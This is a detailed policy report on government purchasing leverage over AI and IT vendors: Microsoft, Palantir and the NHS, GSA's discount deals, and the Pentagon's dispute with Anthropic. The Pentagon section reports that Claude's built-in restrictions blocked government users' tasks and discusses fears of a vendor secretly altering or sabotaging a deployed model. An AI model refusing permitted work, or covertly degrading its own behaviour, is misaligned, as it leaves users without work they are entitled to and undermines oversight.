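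#### The 2023 intrusion and what followed

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, investigated how Chinese hackers stole senior officials' email in 2023. In its spring 2024 report, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and pressed the company to overhaul its security culture. The hackers had forged access with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and the company still could not determine how they had obtained it.

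The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs, which customers on cheaper licences did not have. Microsoft had therefore been charging extra for logs that raised p, the buyer's chance of discovering a failure in the earlier inequality. Soon after the intrusion, it agreed to give those logs to more customers. Years of procurement had not secured this change, and no renewal was at stake, so publicity may have prompted it.

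Microsoft promised to put security "above all else". The board's findings came too late to affect the military's paid renewals of 2022 and 2023. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained that the Defense Department was still increasing its dependence on the company. Later that year, ProPublica reported that large parts of the government relied on Microsoft more than ever. In December, FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts.

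By then the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft's bundling broke antitrust law, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024). Microsoft denied wrongdoing. An antitrust case, unlike a renewal decision, does not depend on whether one agency can manage without the product.

Tillipman told ProPublica that free services let a vendor bypass competition now and tie the agency to that vendor for future purchases. She suggested that the government consider restricting free services in information technology. The one-dollar AI subscriptions that developers offered agencies in 2025 raise the same concern.

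### The NHS break clause

In November 2026, the UK government had to decide whether to use a break clause against Palantir, a supplier that many MPs wanted it to drop. NHS England had awarded a Palantir-led group the contract for the Federated Data Platform in November 2023. The platform connects information in different NHS systems so that hospitals can, for example, match waiting patients to free operating theatres. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, gives the contract's value as up to £330 million over seven years. The MP Martin Wrigley put it at nearly £500 million in an April 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026).

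The contract began in March 2024 and committed NHS England to only three years. NHS England could then extend it by two years, and then by one year on two occasions, to March 2031. The option not to extend in March 2027 became known as the break clause. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, reported that NHS England had to tell the supplier by December 2026 if it was not extending.

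Palantir entered the NHS with a Covid-era contract for a token £1. In a July 2025 hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the company whether it had bought its way in. NHS England later paid £11.5 million to extend a Palantir contract, in effect as a bridge, after a long delay in procuring the new platform, according to HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract*.

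#### The arguments over using it

Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving Palantir. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the company's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged the government to build a replacement or find a British one (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The Health and Social Care Committee cited public mistrust, doubts about the platform's effectiveness and the availability of alternatives (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, 2026). Other critics questioned whether the procurement had been fair and whether the platform suited local hospitals' systems.

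NHS England and Palantir replied that the award followed an open competition and that the platform was improving care. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the programme was among the 14% of major government projects rated green in July 2025. It also lists protections against dependence: users can export data at any time, the contract has terms for moving to another supplier, and NHS staff build and run many of the national products. The NHS owns what it commissions, including the data model that supports the platform, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on.

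These protections did not make ministers willing to leave Palantir. In early November, the *Financial Times* reported that a government review had found it impractical to replace the company within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replied that the switch did not have to happen that quickly, because the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. Hegarty writes for Foxglove, a group that campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS.

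On 16 November, the health minister, James Frith, told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The government will start buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir welcomed the decision and promised more investment in Britain. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, called the decision a possible step forward but objected that ministers could have ended the contract immediately.

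#### Why the clause had so little force

If Hegarty is right about the support period, the platform could have kept running after the break clause was used until as late as March 2029, when the two-year extension ends. But Palantir would have been serving a notice period instead of holding a renewed contract. The comparison depends on what the support would have cost and whether it included improvements or only maintenance. Even so, using the clause may have been less disruptive than a four-month deadline made it seem.

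The timetable was the larger problem. To finish by March 2027, an 18-month procurement had to start by September 2025, when the platform was only 18 months old. By the time ministers were deciding, both sides knew that no replacement was ready.

The next deadline is tight too. A procurement that starts in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, two months before the extension ends. One that starts in October would finish in April 2029, a month too late. The government would then have a strong reason to use the contract's remaining one-year options, which it had promised not to need. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but its final report is due in 2029, when the government may already have chosen the next supplier.

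The dispute was mostly about trust, value and control over data, and Palantir had not refused a safety duty. The changes Frith described, such as open standards and more room for British technology, concern the next contract. But in November ministers had two more years of work to offer and could have asked for some of those changes in return.

### What ties an agency to an AI model

An agency that uses a chatbot only to tidy up emails could probably change supplier in a week. Replacing a model is harder once it is part of an agency's daily work, even though people give every model instructions in ordinary language.

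| What the agency has built or obtained | What it can take to a rival | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Testing and rewording, because models respond differently |
| Agents that use its systems | Instructions and descriptions of tools | Permissions, memory and links built with the vendor's software |
| A fine-tuned model, trained further on its own examples | Usually the examples, but not the model | The training and the tests |
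| Test suites | All of it, if the agency holds the questions and answers | A new baseline for the rival |
| Security accreditation | Some of the paperwork | Approval of the new service |
| Hosting on a classified network | Very little | Installation by a vendor with cleared staff |

Classified hosting is probably the hardest of these to replace, as the military's attempt to move off Claude has shown. A good test suite takes effort to build, but it makes it easier to switch vendors because the agency can find out in days whether a rival does its work well enough. If the suite exists only inside the vendor's testing tool, the agency may lose it just when it needs to test a replacement.

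Shared interfaces make switching easier. If several developers accept requests in the same format, an agency's programmers can send the same task to a different model by changing a few lines of code, though they still have to check the answers. A platform such as Amazon's Bedrock makes switching easier still, because an agency can reach several developers' models through one contract and one set of security controls. The agency then depends less on each developer and more on the platform. The NHS depended on Palantir in this way because Palantir supplied the layer that connected everybody else's systems.

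An agency can run its own copy of an open-weight model for as long as it likes, and no vendor can withdraw that copy or raise its price. This strengthens the agency's threat to leave a closed developer. But if the agency left, it might have no contract with the open model's developer, and so no one it could hold to an audit or reporting duty. It would have to do more of the safety testing itself.

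Greenstein's result about old IBM machines suggests that a model's retirement is a good time to compare suppliers. Frontier developers retire models often, and each time an agency must retest its prompts and agents even if it stays with the same company, so switching to a rival adds less work then than at any other time. GSA's AI clause normally provides 30 days of side-by-side access for a major version. An agency could use that period to test a competitor's model on the same tasks, and arrange for its option date to fall soon afterwards.

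### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

#### Portability terms

Portability terms give a buyer the right to take its data and other work elsewhere in a usable form. The most relevant evidence, Greenstein's study, is indirect. It found that the incumbent's advantage depended heavily on whether an office could keep its existing work after an upgrade, so making that work usable on a rival's system should reduce the advantage. Ministers extended the NHS contract even though it covered export and migration, which shows the limits of a written right.

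For AI, a right to export "government data" is too narrow if it leaves out prompts, agent instructions, training examples, test results and logs.

> *Illustrative clause:* "Once a year, and at the end of the contract, the Contractor shall deliver all prompts, agent configurations, fine-tuning data and test suites created for the Government, in formats that another supplier can use."

An agency should ask for this before award, when it costs a vendor little to agree.

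#### A second supplier

The Microsoft case is a reason to keep a second supplier. Agencies that had separate security vendors could refuse G5 for years, and former salespeople said the sales plan included removing those vendors. It does not show how much a second supplier would improve safety, because nobody was negotiating a safety duty.

In the renewal model's invented figures, the vendor ignored a $4 million duty when L was $30 million and S was about $40 million. Suppose the agency spends $2 million a year keeping a rival's model connected and tested, and this lowers S to about $30 million. The vendor then sees an even chance of losing the renewal after a detected breach. Its expected loss rises from nothing to $10 million, so it complies.

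A second supplier helps only if its product doesn't rely on the same developer's model as the first. An agency might buy Claude from a reseller and an office assistant from Microsoft, then discover that the assistant also runs on Claude. The agency also needs at least one developer that will accept the safety duty. It is most likely to find one when the duty is easy to meet or when a smaller developer badly wants the work.

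#### Rehearsed exits

In a rehearsed exit, the agency briefly moves some real work to another supplier and records what breaks. The mainframe studies, the Microsoft case and the NHS case don't test this directly. NHS England tests the platform's disaster recovery every year and has a contractual right to take control of the service in an extreme event, but recovering a service is different from replacing its supplier.

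Rehearsing an exit would at least replace guesses about how hard it is to leave with a measurement. In the NHS dispute, the government and its critics disagreed about whether leaving was practical, and neither side could point to a trial. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. That plan would have been much more useful in 2025. A rehearsal that goes badly will show the vendor how dependent the agency is, so the agency should run the first one early, when it can still fix the problems it finds.

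#### Staggered expiry dates

An agency with two AI suppliers can arrange for their contracts to end at different times. If one ends in March and the other in September, the agency negotiates with the first supplier while the second is committed for another six months at a known price. Each contract needs enough spare capacity to take on the other supplier's work.

Staggering contract end dates across the whole government has a drawback, because a developer that faces one small agency each month risks little by refusing a safety duty. If every contract ended on the same day, the developer would risk all its federal revenue, but the government would have to replace everything at once, so its threat would be harder to believe. There is no direct evidence for this idea, and the best arrangement is probably to negotiate the safety terms centrally and let each agency's order expire on its own date.

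#### Compulsory competition

British MPs also proposed making public bodies hold a new competition at set intervals. In October 2026 the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in that includes more use of open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Compulsory competition has a mixed record, as the French bus tenders showed. It helps most when the buyer has already made switching vendors affordable, and the mainframe evidence suggests that buyers should start working on this before they install the first system.

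## The federal AI discounts and their renewal in 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered US agencies their models for a dollar or less. The offers ran out in the late summer and autumn of 2026, just as agencies were starting to rely on the products. That gave GSA a chance to ask for safety duties in return for the paid business that would follow. The results GSA has published are mostly about price. OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's standard AI terms, but none of the three announced renewals mentions a new audit right, incident-reporting duty or right to test.

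GSA made these agreements through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. Agencies then place their own orders, and GSA's *OneGov IT* says they must still follow the usual competition rules.

### The first offers

OpenAI's offer came first. GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. A GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* said the product had previously cost $191 per user a year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year instead of $1.

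Anthropic followed within a week. GSA (2025) gave the price of Claude as $1 per agency for up to a year and opened the offer to all three branches of government. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a list from May 2026, gave the price as $1 per user. The reseller's guide, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, gave it as $1 per agency and limited the offer to Claude's Haiku and Sonnet models. An agency with 50,000 staff would pay $1 at the per-agency price and $50,000 at the per-user price, and even the larger sum is far less than the $9.55 million that ChatGPT would have cost it at the old price.

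Google charged $0.47 per agency for 12 months of Gemini for Government and added discounts on its cloud services. In September 2025, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, which GSA (2025) called its lowest price and longest term to date. An agency could sign up with all four developers for a total of $2.89 at the per-agency prices.

### What happened when the offers ended

| Developer | First offer | Extensions | Terms in late November 2026 |
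|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, to 30 September 2026 | None | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency or user, to 10 August 2026 | To 30 September, then 31 October | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, to 30 September 2026 | To 15 November, then 28 February 2027 | $0.47 per agency |

OpenAI settled early, and on 10 September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement to start on 1 October. Agencies would pay half price for the tokens (small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill usage) that they used, with no minimum order. OpenAI also waived its monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), and extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments.

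The new agreement is a good discount on standard rates but a large price rise from the year before. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users who each consume $10 of tokens a month at list price. It would pay $3 million a year at standard rates, including licence fees, and $600,000 under the new agreement, up from $1 the year before.

Anthropic's renewal took longer. GSA first moved the end of the Claude offer from 10 August to 30 September, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) then reported a further extension to 31 October. On 27 October, the company announced a 40% discount on usage, again with no minimum and open to state and local buyers.

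Google has still not moved to paid use. Carahsoft had warned agencies in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* that the Gemini price "expires strictly on September 30, 2026". Google extended it to 15 November. The offer lapsed that day, and two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google declined to comment and GSA did not immediately respond. An agency that saw this deadline move twice would have little reason to prepare for the next one.

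### What GSA obtained

GSA has not published its negotiating position, so outsiders can see what it got but not what it asked for.

| Subject | OpenAI's renewal | Anthropic's renewal | Google's extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Half price for usage, no licence fee | 40% off usage | Unchanged |
| Use of agency data | Existing promise not to train on it | No change announced | No change announced |
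| GSA's AI terms | Included | Not mentioned by Anthropic | Not mentioned |
| Reports on usage | Required | Not mentioned by Anthropic | Not mentioned |
| New audit, incident-reporting or testing duty | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Besides the discount, the OpenAI agreement contains three terms that GSA left out of its press release. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that draws on GSA's OneGov page, lists most-favoured pricing, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and a progress review after one year. Most-favoured pricing generally means that the seller must not give comparable customers a better price.

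The usage data could help with safety indirectly. If it shows which agencies use ChatGPT most, GSA can see where leaving would be hardest and start testing alternatives there. But the data covers only usage and savings, so an agency wouldn't learn from it about a failed safety test or a weakened guardrail.

OpenAI's promise not to train its models on agency data protects the buyer, but it predates the renewal. OpenAI made it in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* when it launched the first offer.

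The reference to GSA's AI terms is harder to judge because GSA's release said only that they help to safeguard government data, and GSA did not issue its final AI clause until later in September. If OpenAI's agreement includes that clause, the government got its right to test ChatGPT from a standard form that GSA wrote for every vendor, rather than by withholding OpenAI's renewal. Anthropic's new agreement came after the clause became compulsory in new GSA contracts, but adding a discount to an existing schedule contract would not necessarily trigger the clause. An agency would need to check its own order before relying on it.

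The renewals did help with safety duties in one way, by letting agencies buy from OpenAI and Anthropic directly as well as through resellers. An agency that buys directly can put an audit or reporting duty in its order to the developer, though either developer might not accept one from a single agency.

GSA's general approach probably explains part of the result. The agency says OneGov adopts commercial terms "wherever possible" and limits government-specific requirements to those that are essential. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* asks vendors that want to make an offer to submit a company overview, a list of products they already sell to the government, and proposed prices or discounts. GSA could also ask for a list of recent safety tests at this stage, when a vendor is most eager to be accepted.

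The federal government has obtained terms other than price in other agreements. Microsoft's OneGov agreement waives the fees for moving data out of its Azure cloud service, which makes leaving cheaper. The agreement also gives agencies a free first year of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and 70% off the upgrade from its G3 licence to G5, which many agencies kept paying for after an earlier free trial.

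### What a vendor loses by leaving

A developer that charges an agency $1 loses $1 if the agency leaves, and it saves the cost of running the service. The first offers themselves therefore gave GSA almost no leverage. The developers' main stake was the paid business they hoped would follow. In the compliance inequality, R, the profit that depends on renewal, was close to zero during the first year and much larger at the end of it.

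Introductory pricing also makes the buyer more dependent while it lasts, so by the time a developer has a lot to lose, its customers may too. OpenAI said in September that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), use of Claude across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies were contending with dependence on promotional prices.

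Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said GSA had started the offers because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase. That defence is reasonable, because an agency that used the year to compare Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on its own work now knows which could replace the others. It can threaten to leave more credibly than an agency that bought a single product at full price. But an agency that gave everyone ChatGPT and tried nothing else is in a weaker bargaining position than before.

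The renewed discounts reduce what the developers stand to lose. Suppose it costs OpenAI $40 to serve usage with a list price of $100. OpenAI earns $60 at full price and $10 at half price. Usage would have to grow sixfold before OpenAI had as much profit to lose as at full price. By securing lower prices, GSA thus gave up some of its leverage over everything else.

Withholding the discount is also a weak threat. If GSA had refused to sign with OpenAI because the company would not accept an audit, agencies could still have bought ChatGPT at the normal price, and some probably would have. OpenAI would have lost customers but earned more from those that stayed. Making the refusal costly for OpenAI would require GSA to stop offering ChatGPT on its schedule, or the White House to tell agencies not to buy it by any route.

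The published terms fix a percentage discount rather than a price per token, so an agency's price can still rise. If OpenAI raised a list price from $10 to $14, an agency's half-price rate would rise from $5 to $7. Wilkinson also cites the research firm Gartner's warning that customers find usage-based costs hard to predict. An agency whose bill doubles may cut its use of a model because of cost rather than safety, and the developer may not be able to tell which was the reason.

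### How large federal custom is

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's annualized revenue, its recent income projected over a year, at about $50 billion. The best-known federal figure for comparison is the $200 million in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon spent all of that in one year, it would be 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

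The department may spend much less than $200 million, which is the most it can spend under the agreement without raising the limit. If officials order a $2 million prototype and nothing more, the developer receives 1% of that maximum, even though press reports still describe the agreement as "worth up to $200 million." The vendor has money at stake only to the extent that it expects further orders.

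GSA says that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 in savings per employee, but GSA does not explain how it calculated the total. If it measured savings against list prices, the total includes discounts on products that agencies would never have bought at those prices, and it shows what developers gave up on paper rather than what the government paid them.

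Two rough estimates indicate the possible scale of spending. If GSA had bought ChatGPT for all 3.5 million employees at the old price of $191, it would have paid about $670 million a year. The second estimate uses Anthropic's forecast that its new discount will save the government $1 billion. At a 40% discount, saving that much requires $2.5 billion of usage at list price, for which the buyers would pay $1.5 billion. If the forecast covers the whole agreement, which lasts about 27 months, they would also pay roughly $670 million a year. Anthropic has not said how it made the forecast, and a company announcing a discount has an incentive to make it sound large.

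An annual $670 million would be about 1.3% of OpenAI's revenue. The government could still have leverage, because a vendor deciding whether to accept a duty should compare the profit at stake with the cost of the duty, not with its total revenue. If the vendor kept 10% of the $670 million as profit, refusing would put $67 million a year at risk, so an audit costing $4 million would be well worth accepting.

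Because federal sales are a small share of a developer's revenue, GSA has less leverage over duties whose cost grows with the whole business. If the government asked a developer to hold back every new model for a month of testing, and the delay cost 1% of annual revenue, the developer would lose $500 million and would be better off giving up its federal customers. On these figures, GSA could plausibly secure test accounts, incident reports and a yearly inspection, but not a say over when the company releases its models to everyone else.

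### Reputation, contractors and state buyers

Besides bringing in revenue, a federal agreement can help a developer win other customers. In its renewal announcement, Anthropic described how a federal security team had used one of its models to find and fix a flaw that a human test had missed. A bank or hospital might find that more persuasive than an advertisement. Agencies can also authorise their contractors to buy products through OneGov for government work, so the agreement can bring in companies that never negotiated with the developer.

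State and local governments may matter more than the federal government. OpenAI says its new offer covers a public workforce of about 23 million people, several times the number of federal employees that GSA mentions. If OpenAI were paid $100 per person a year, it would receive $2.3 billion, or 4.6% of its current revenue. GSA could have used access to this market in its bargain.

However, developers can also get that access without GSA. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026) reported a separate arrangement for California in June, four months before the federal agreement included states. A developer that lost its OneGov agreement could still approach large states one by one.

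Google has the most other federal business linked to its AI offer. The Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, the company's office software, for more than 70,000 employees. At the promotional prices Carahsoft quotes, those licences would cost between $12.4 million and $18 million a year, depending on the version. Google therefore has a reason to keep agencies happy with its $0.47 chatbot, even though the chatbot earns it almost nothing. GSA could bargain over the two products together, but an agency that had moved its email to Google would find it harder to threaten to leave.

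Anthropic may have valued its civilian customers more than usual in October because it was fighting the Pentagon in court. An agreement with GSA helped show other buyers that the rest of the government still wanted its products.

### A 27-month agreement and a one-month extension

A one-month extension lets a buyer leave sooner, but how much leverage that gives depends on what the vendor earns in the month and whether the buyer could actually leave. In October 2026, Anthropic was supplying Claude for a dollar. If GSA had let the offer lapse, agencies would have had a harder time than Anthropic. They would have had to pay more or move their work within weeks, while Anthropic would have lost almost no income.

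The extension was useful to GSA only because it had not yet agreed to the longer deal. Suppose a developer makes $2 million a month in profit from federal customers who pay for their usage, and GSA wants it to build a $12 million secure environment for government testers. One month's profit would not cover the cost, but 27 months' profit would total $54 million. If GSA grants a one-month extension and makes the long agreement conditional on the testing environment, the developer stands to lose $54 million by refusing. If GSA signs the long agreement first, it can no longer withhold that agreement to get the environment built.

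GSA had the most leverage over OpenAI in early September 2026 and over Anthropic in late October, just before it signed. OpenAI's agreement runs until the end of 2028, and its models will change many times before then.

Neither GSA agreement has a minimum order, so an agency unhappy with ChatGPT can send its next task to Claude without owing OpenAI anything. That gives the buyer some leverage throughout the term, not only at the end. But the leverage is split among thousands of separate offices, and only those with a second model ready can use it. Few would move their work over a missed safety report.

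OpenAI's one-year checkpoint could return the decision to GSA. It should fall around October 2027, with 15 months left. In the example, those months are worth $30 million in profit, still more than the testing environment costs. The published summary gives no consequence for failing the checkpoint, and without one it would only be a review of progress. Ending the discount would mostly hurt agencies, so stopping new orders would be a better consequence.

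> *Illustrative clause:* "Agencies may place new orders after the first anniversary only if the Contractor has given Government testers access to each model it supplied during the year."

GSA has a better opportunity before then. According to GSA, its offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity all end in February or March 2027. None of the three companies has agreed to a paid successor yet, so each still has something to gain. GSA already has discounted access to ChatGPT and Claude for almost two more years, with no obligation to spend anything on either, so it could manage without a new agreement with any one of the three. It could make evaluation access a condition of all three renewals, but it would need to tell the companies well before the end of February, while agencies still have time to switch.

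## The Pentagon and Anthropic: buying power used to remove a vendor's limits

While GSA asked AI developers for little besides low prices, the Pentagon demanded in early 2026 that Anthropic drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Their agreement still had more than a year left. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from all federal business, while requiring it to keep serving the military for up to six months.

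### Two limits in a usage policy

The agreement began in July 2025. Tillipman describes it as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling, so it was due to end in July 2027. The military already had access to Claude through other routes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

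Those partners had agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the partners' policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and its records contain no mention of a supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

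In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic it would have to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

### From a contract term to a government-wide ban

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. A use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a stricter one for AI (Defense One, 2026). He also favoured models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as the terms of its contract.

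The deadline fell a year before Anthropic's agreement was due to end. The department could have let the agreement run out and bought elsewhere in the meantime. Instead, at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous and invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

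Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days before the email, Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

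### Operational control against reliability and rights

A military planning an operation needs to know that its tools will work. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons why the department feared Claude might not. Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the usage policy covered an ongoing overseas military operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

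The department also objected to a private company making rules for the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over Anthropic's executives. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, though a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for an answer.

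Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Models like Claude sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and a mistake in targeting could kill the wrong people. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough to choose and attack targets alone. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

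On surveillance, Anthropic argued that obeying the law was not enough, because legislators had not written it with AI in mind. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) supported this view in a brief to the appeals court. They described how AI could search the enormous collections of personal data that agencies already hold, and argued that existing law did too little to protect people from this. A ban on unlawful surveillance would do little to prevent such searches if most of them were lawful.

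During the litigation, the department backed away from its most alarming claim. Michael had warned on 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that a model installed on the department's systems does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that a new version replaces it only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered no evidence against this, and a week later Michael was writing only about the risk from future updates.

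That left the possibility that Anthropic might train a hidden limit into a later version and that testers might miss it. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust. A company that objects strongly to a use has more motive to obstruct it than one that doesn't care, but secret sabotage is a much more extreme step than open refusal.

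### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who might sabotage a system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
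| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and the wider ban | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the department considered essential |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that § 3252 concerns covert acts by hostile parties, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had acted without giving it a chance to respond. The department had also skipped steps that Congress required, including properly considering less drastic measures. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin left the department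 free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

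The rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but they are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

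On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the department's exclusion of Claude stands under § 4713, while Lin's ruling blocks the ban for the rest of the government.

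### How civilian agencies came back

Civilian agencies had obeyed Trump's order at once. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The March injunction lifted the order less than a month later. It didn't require agencies to use Claude, but it let them buy it again, and by October GSA had negotiated the 40% discount.

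The product also helped bring the government back. In April, after briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered to selected users for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the White House budget office was preparing for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, which was then telling the courts that Anthropic could not be trusted.

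The administration was still divided in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and Michael replied that the designation remained in force, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

Some business was harder to win back. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

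### How hard Claude was to replace

The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week of Trump's order, but the military allowed itself more time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. That set the deadline in early September.

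The military's conduct during the phase-out period is better evidence of lock-in than the period itself, because any large organisation needs time to change software. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran after the designation. Tillipman cites reporting by the *Washington Post* that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, was proposing targets there. The *Post* also reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

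Lin's ruling, the most detailed public account of the dispute, includes no figure for the cost or time of replacing Claude, but it suggests why replacement takes longer for classified work. Before the military can use a new model, the department and its cloud providers must test its security and performance. The vendor may also need clearance, and Anthropic's facility clearance had taken 18 months. A rival that applied for one in March 2026 and waited as long would have received it in September 2027, a year after the phase-out ended. This is close to a worst case, because rivals that already had cleared staff could move much faster.

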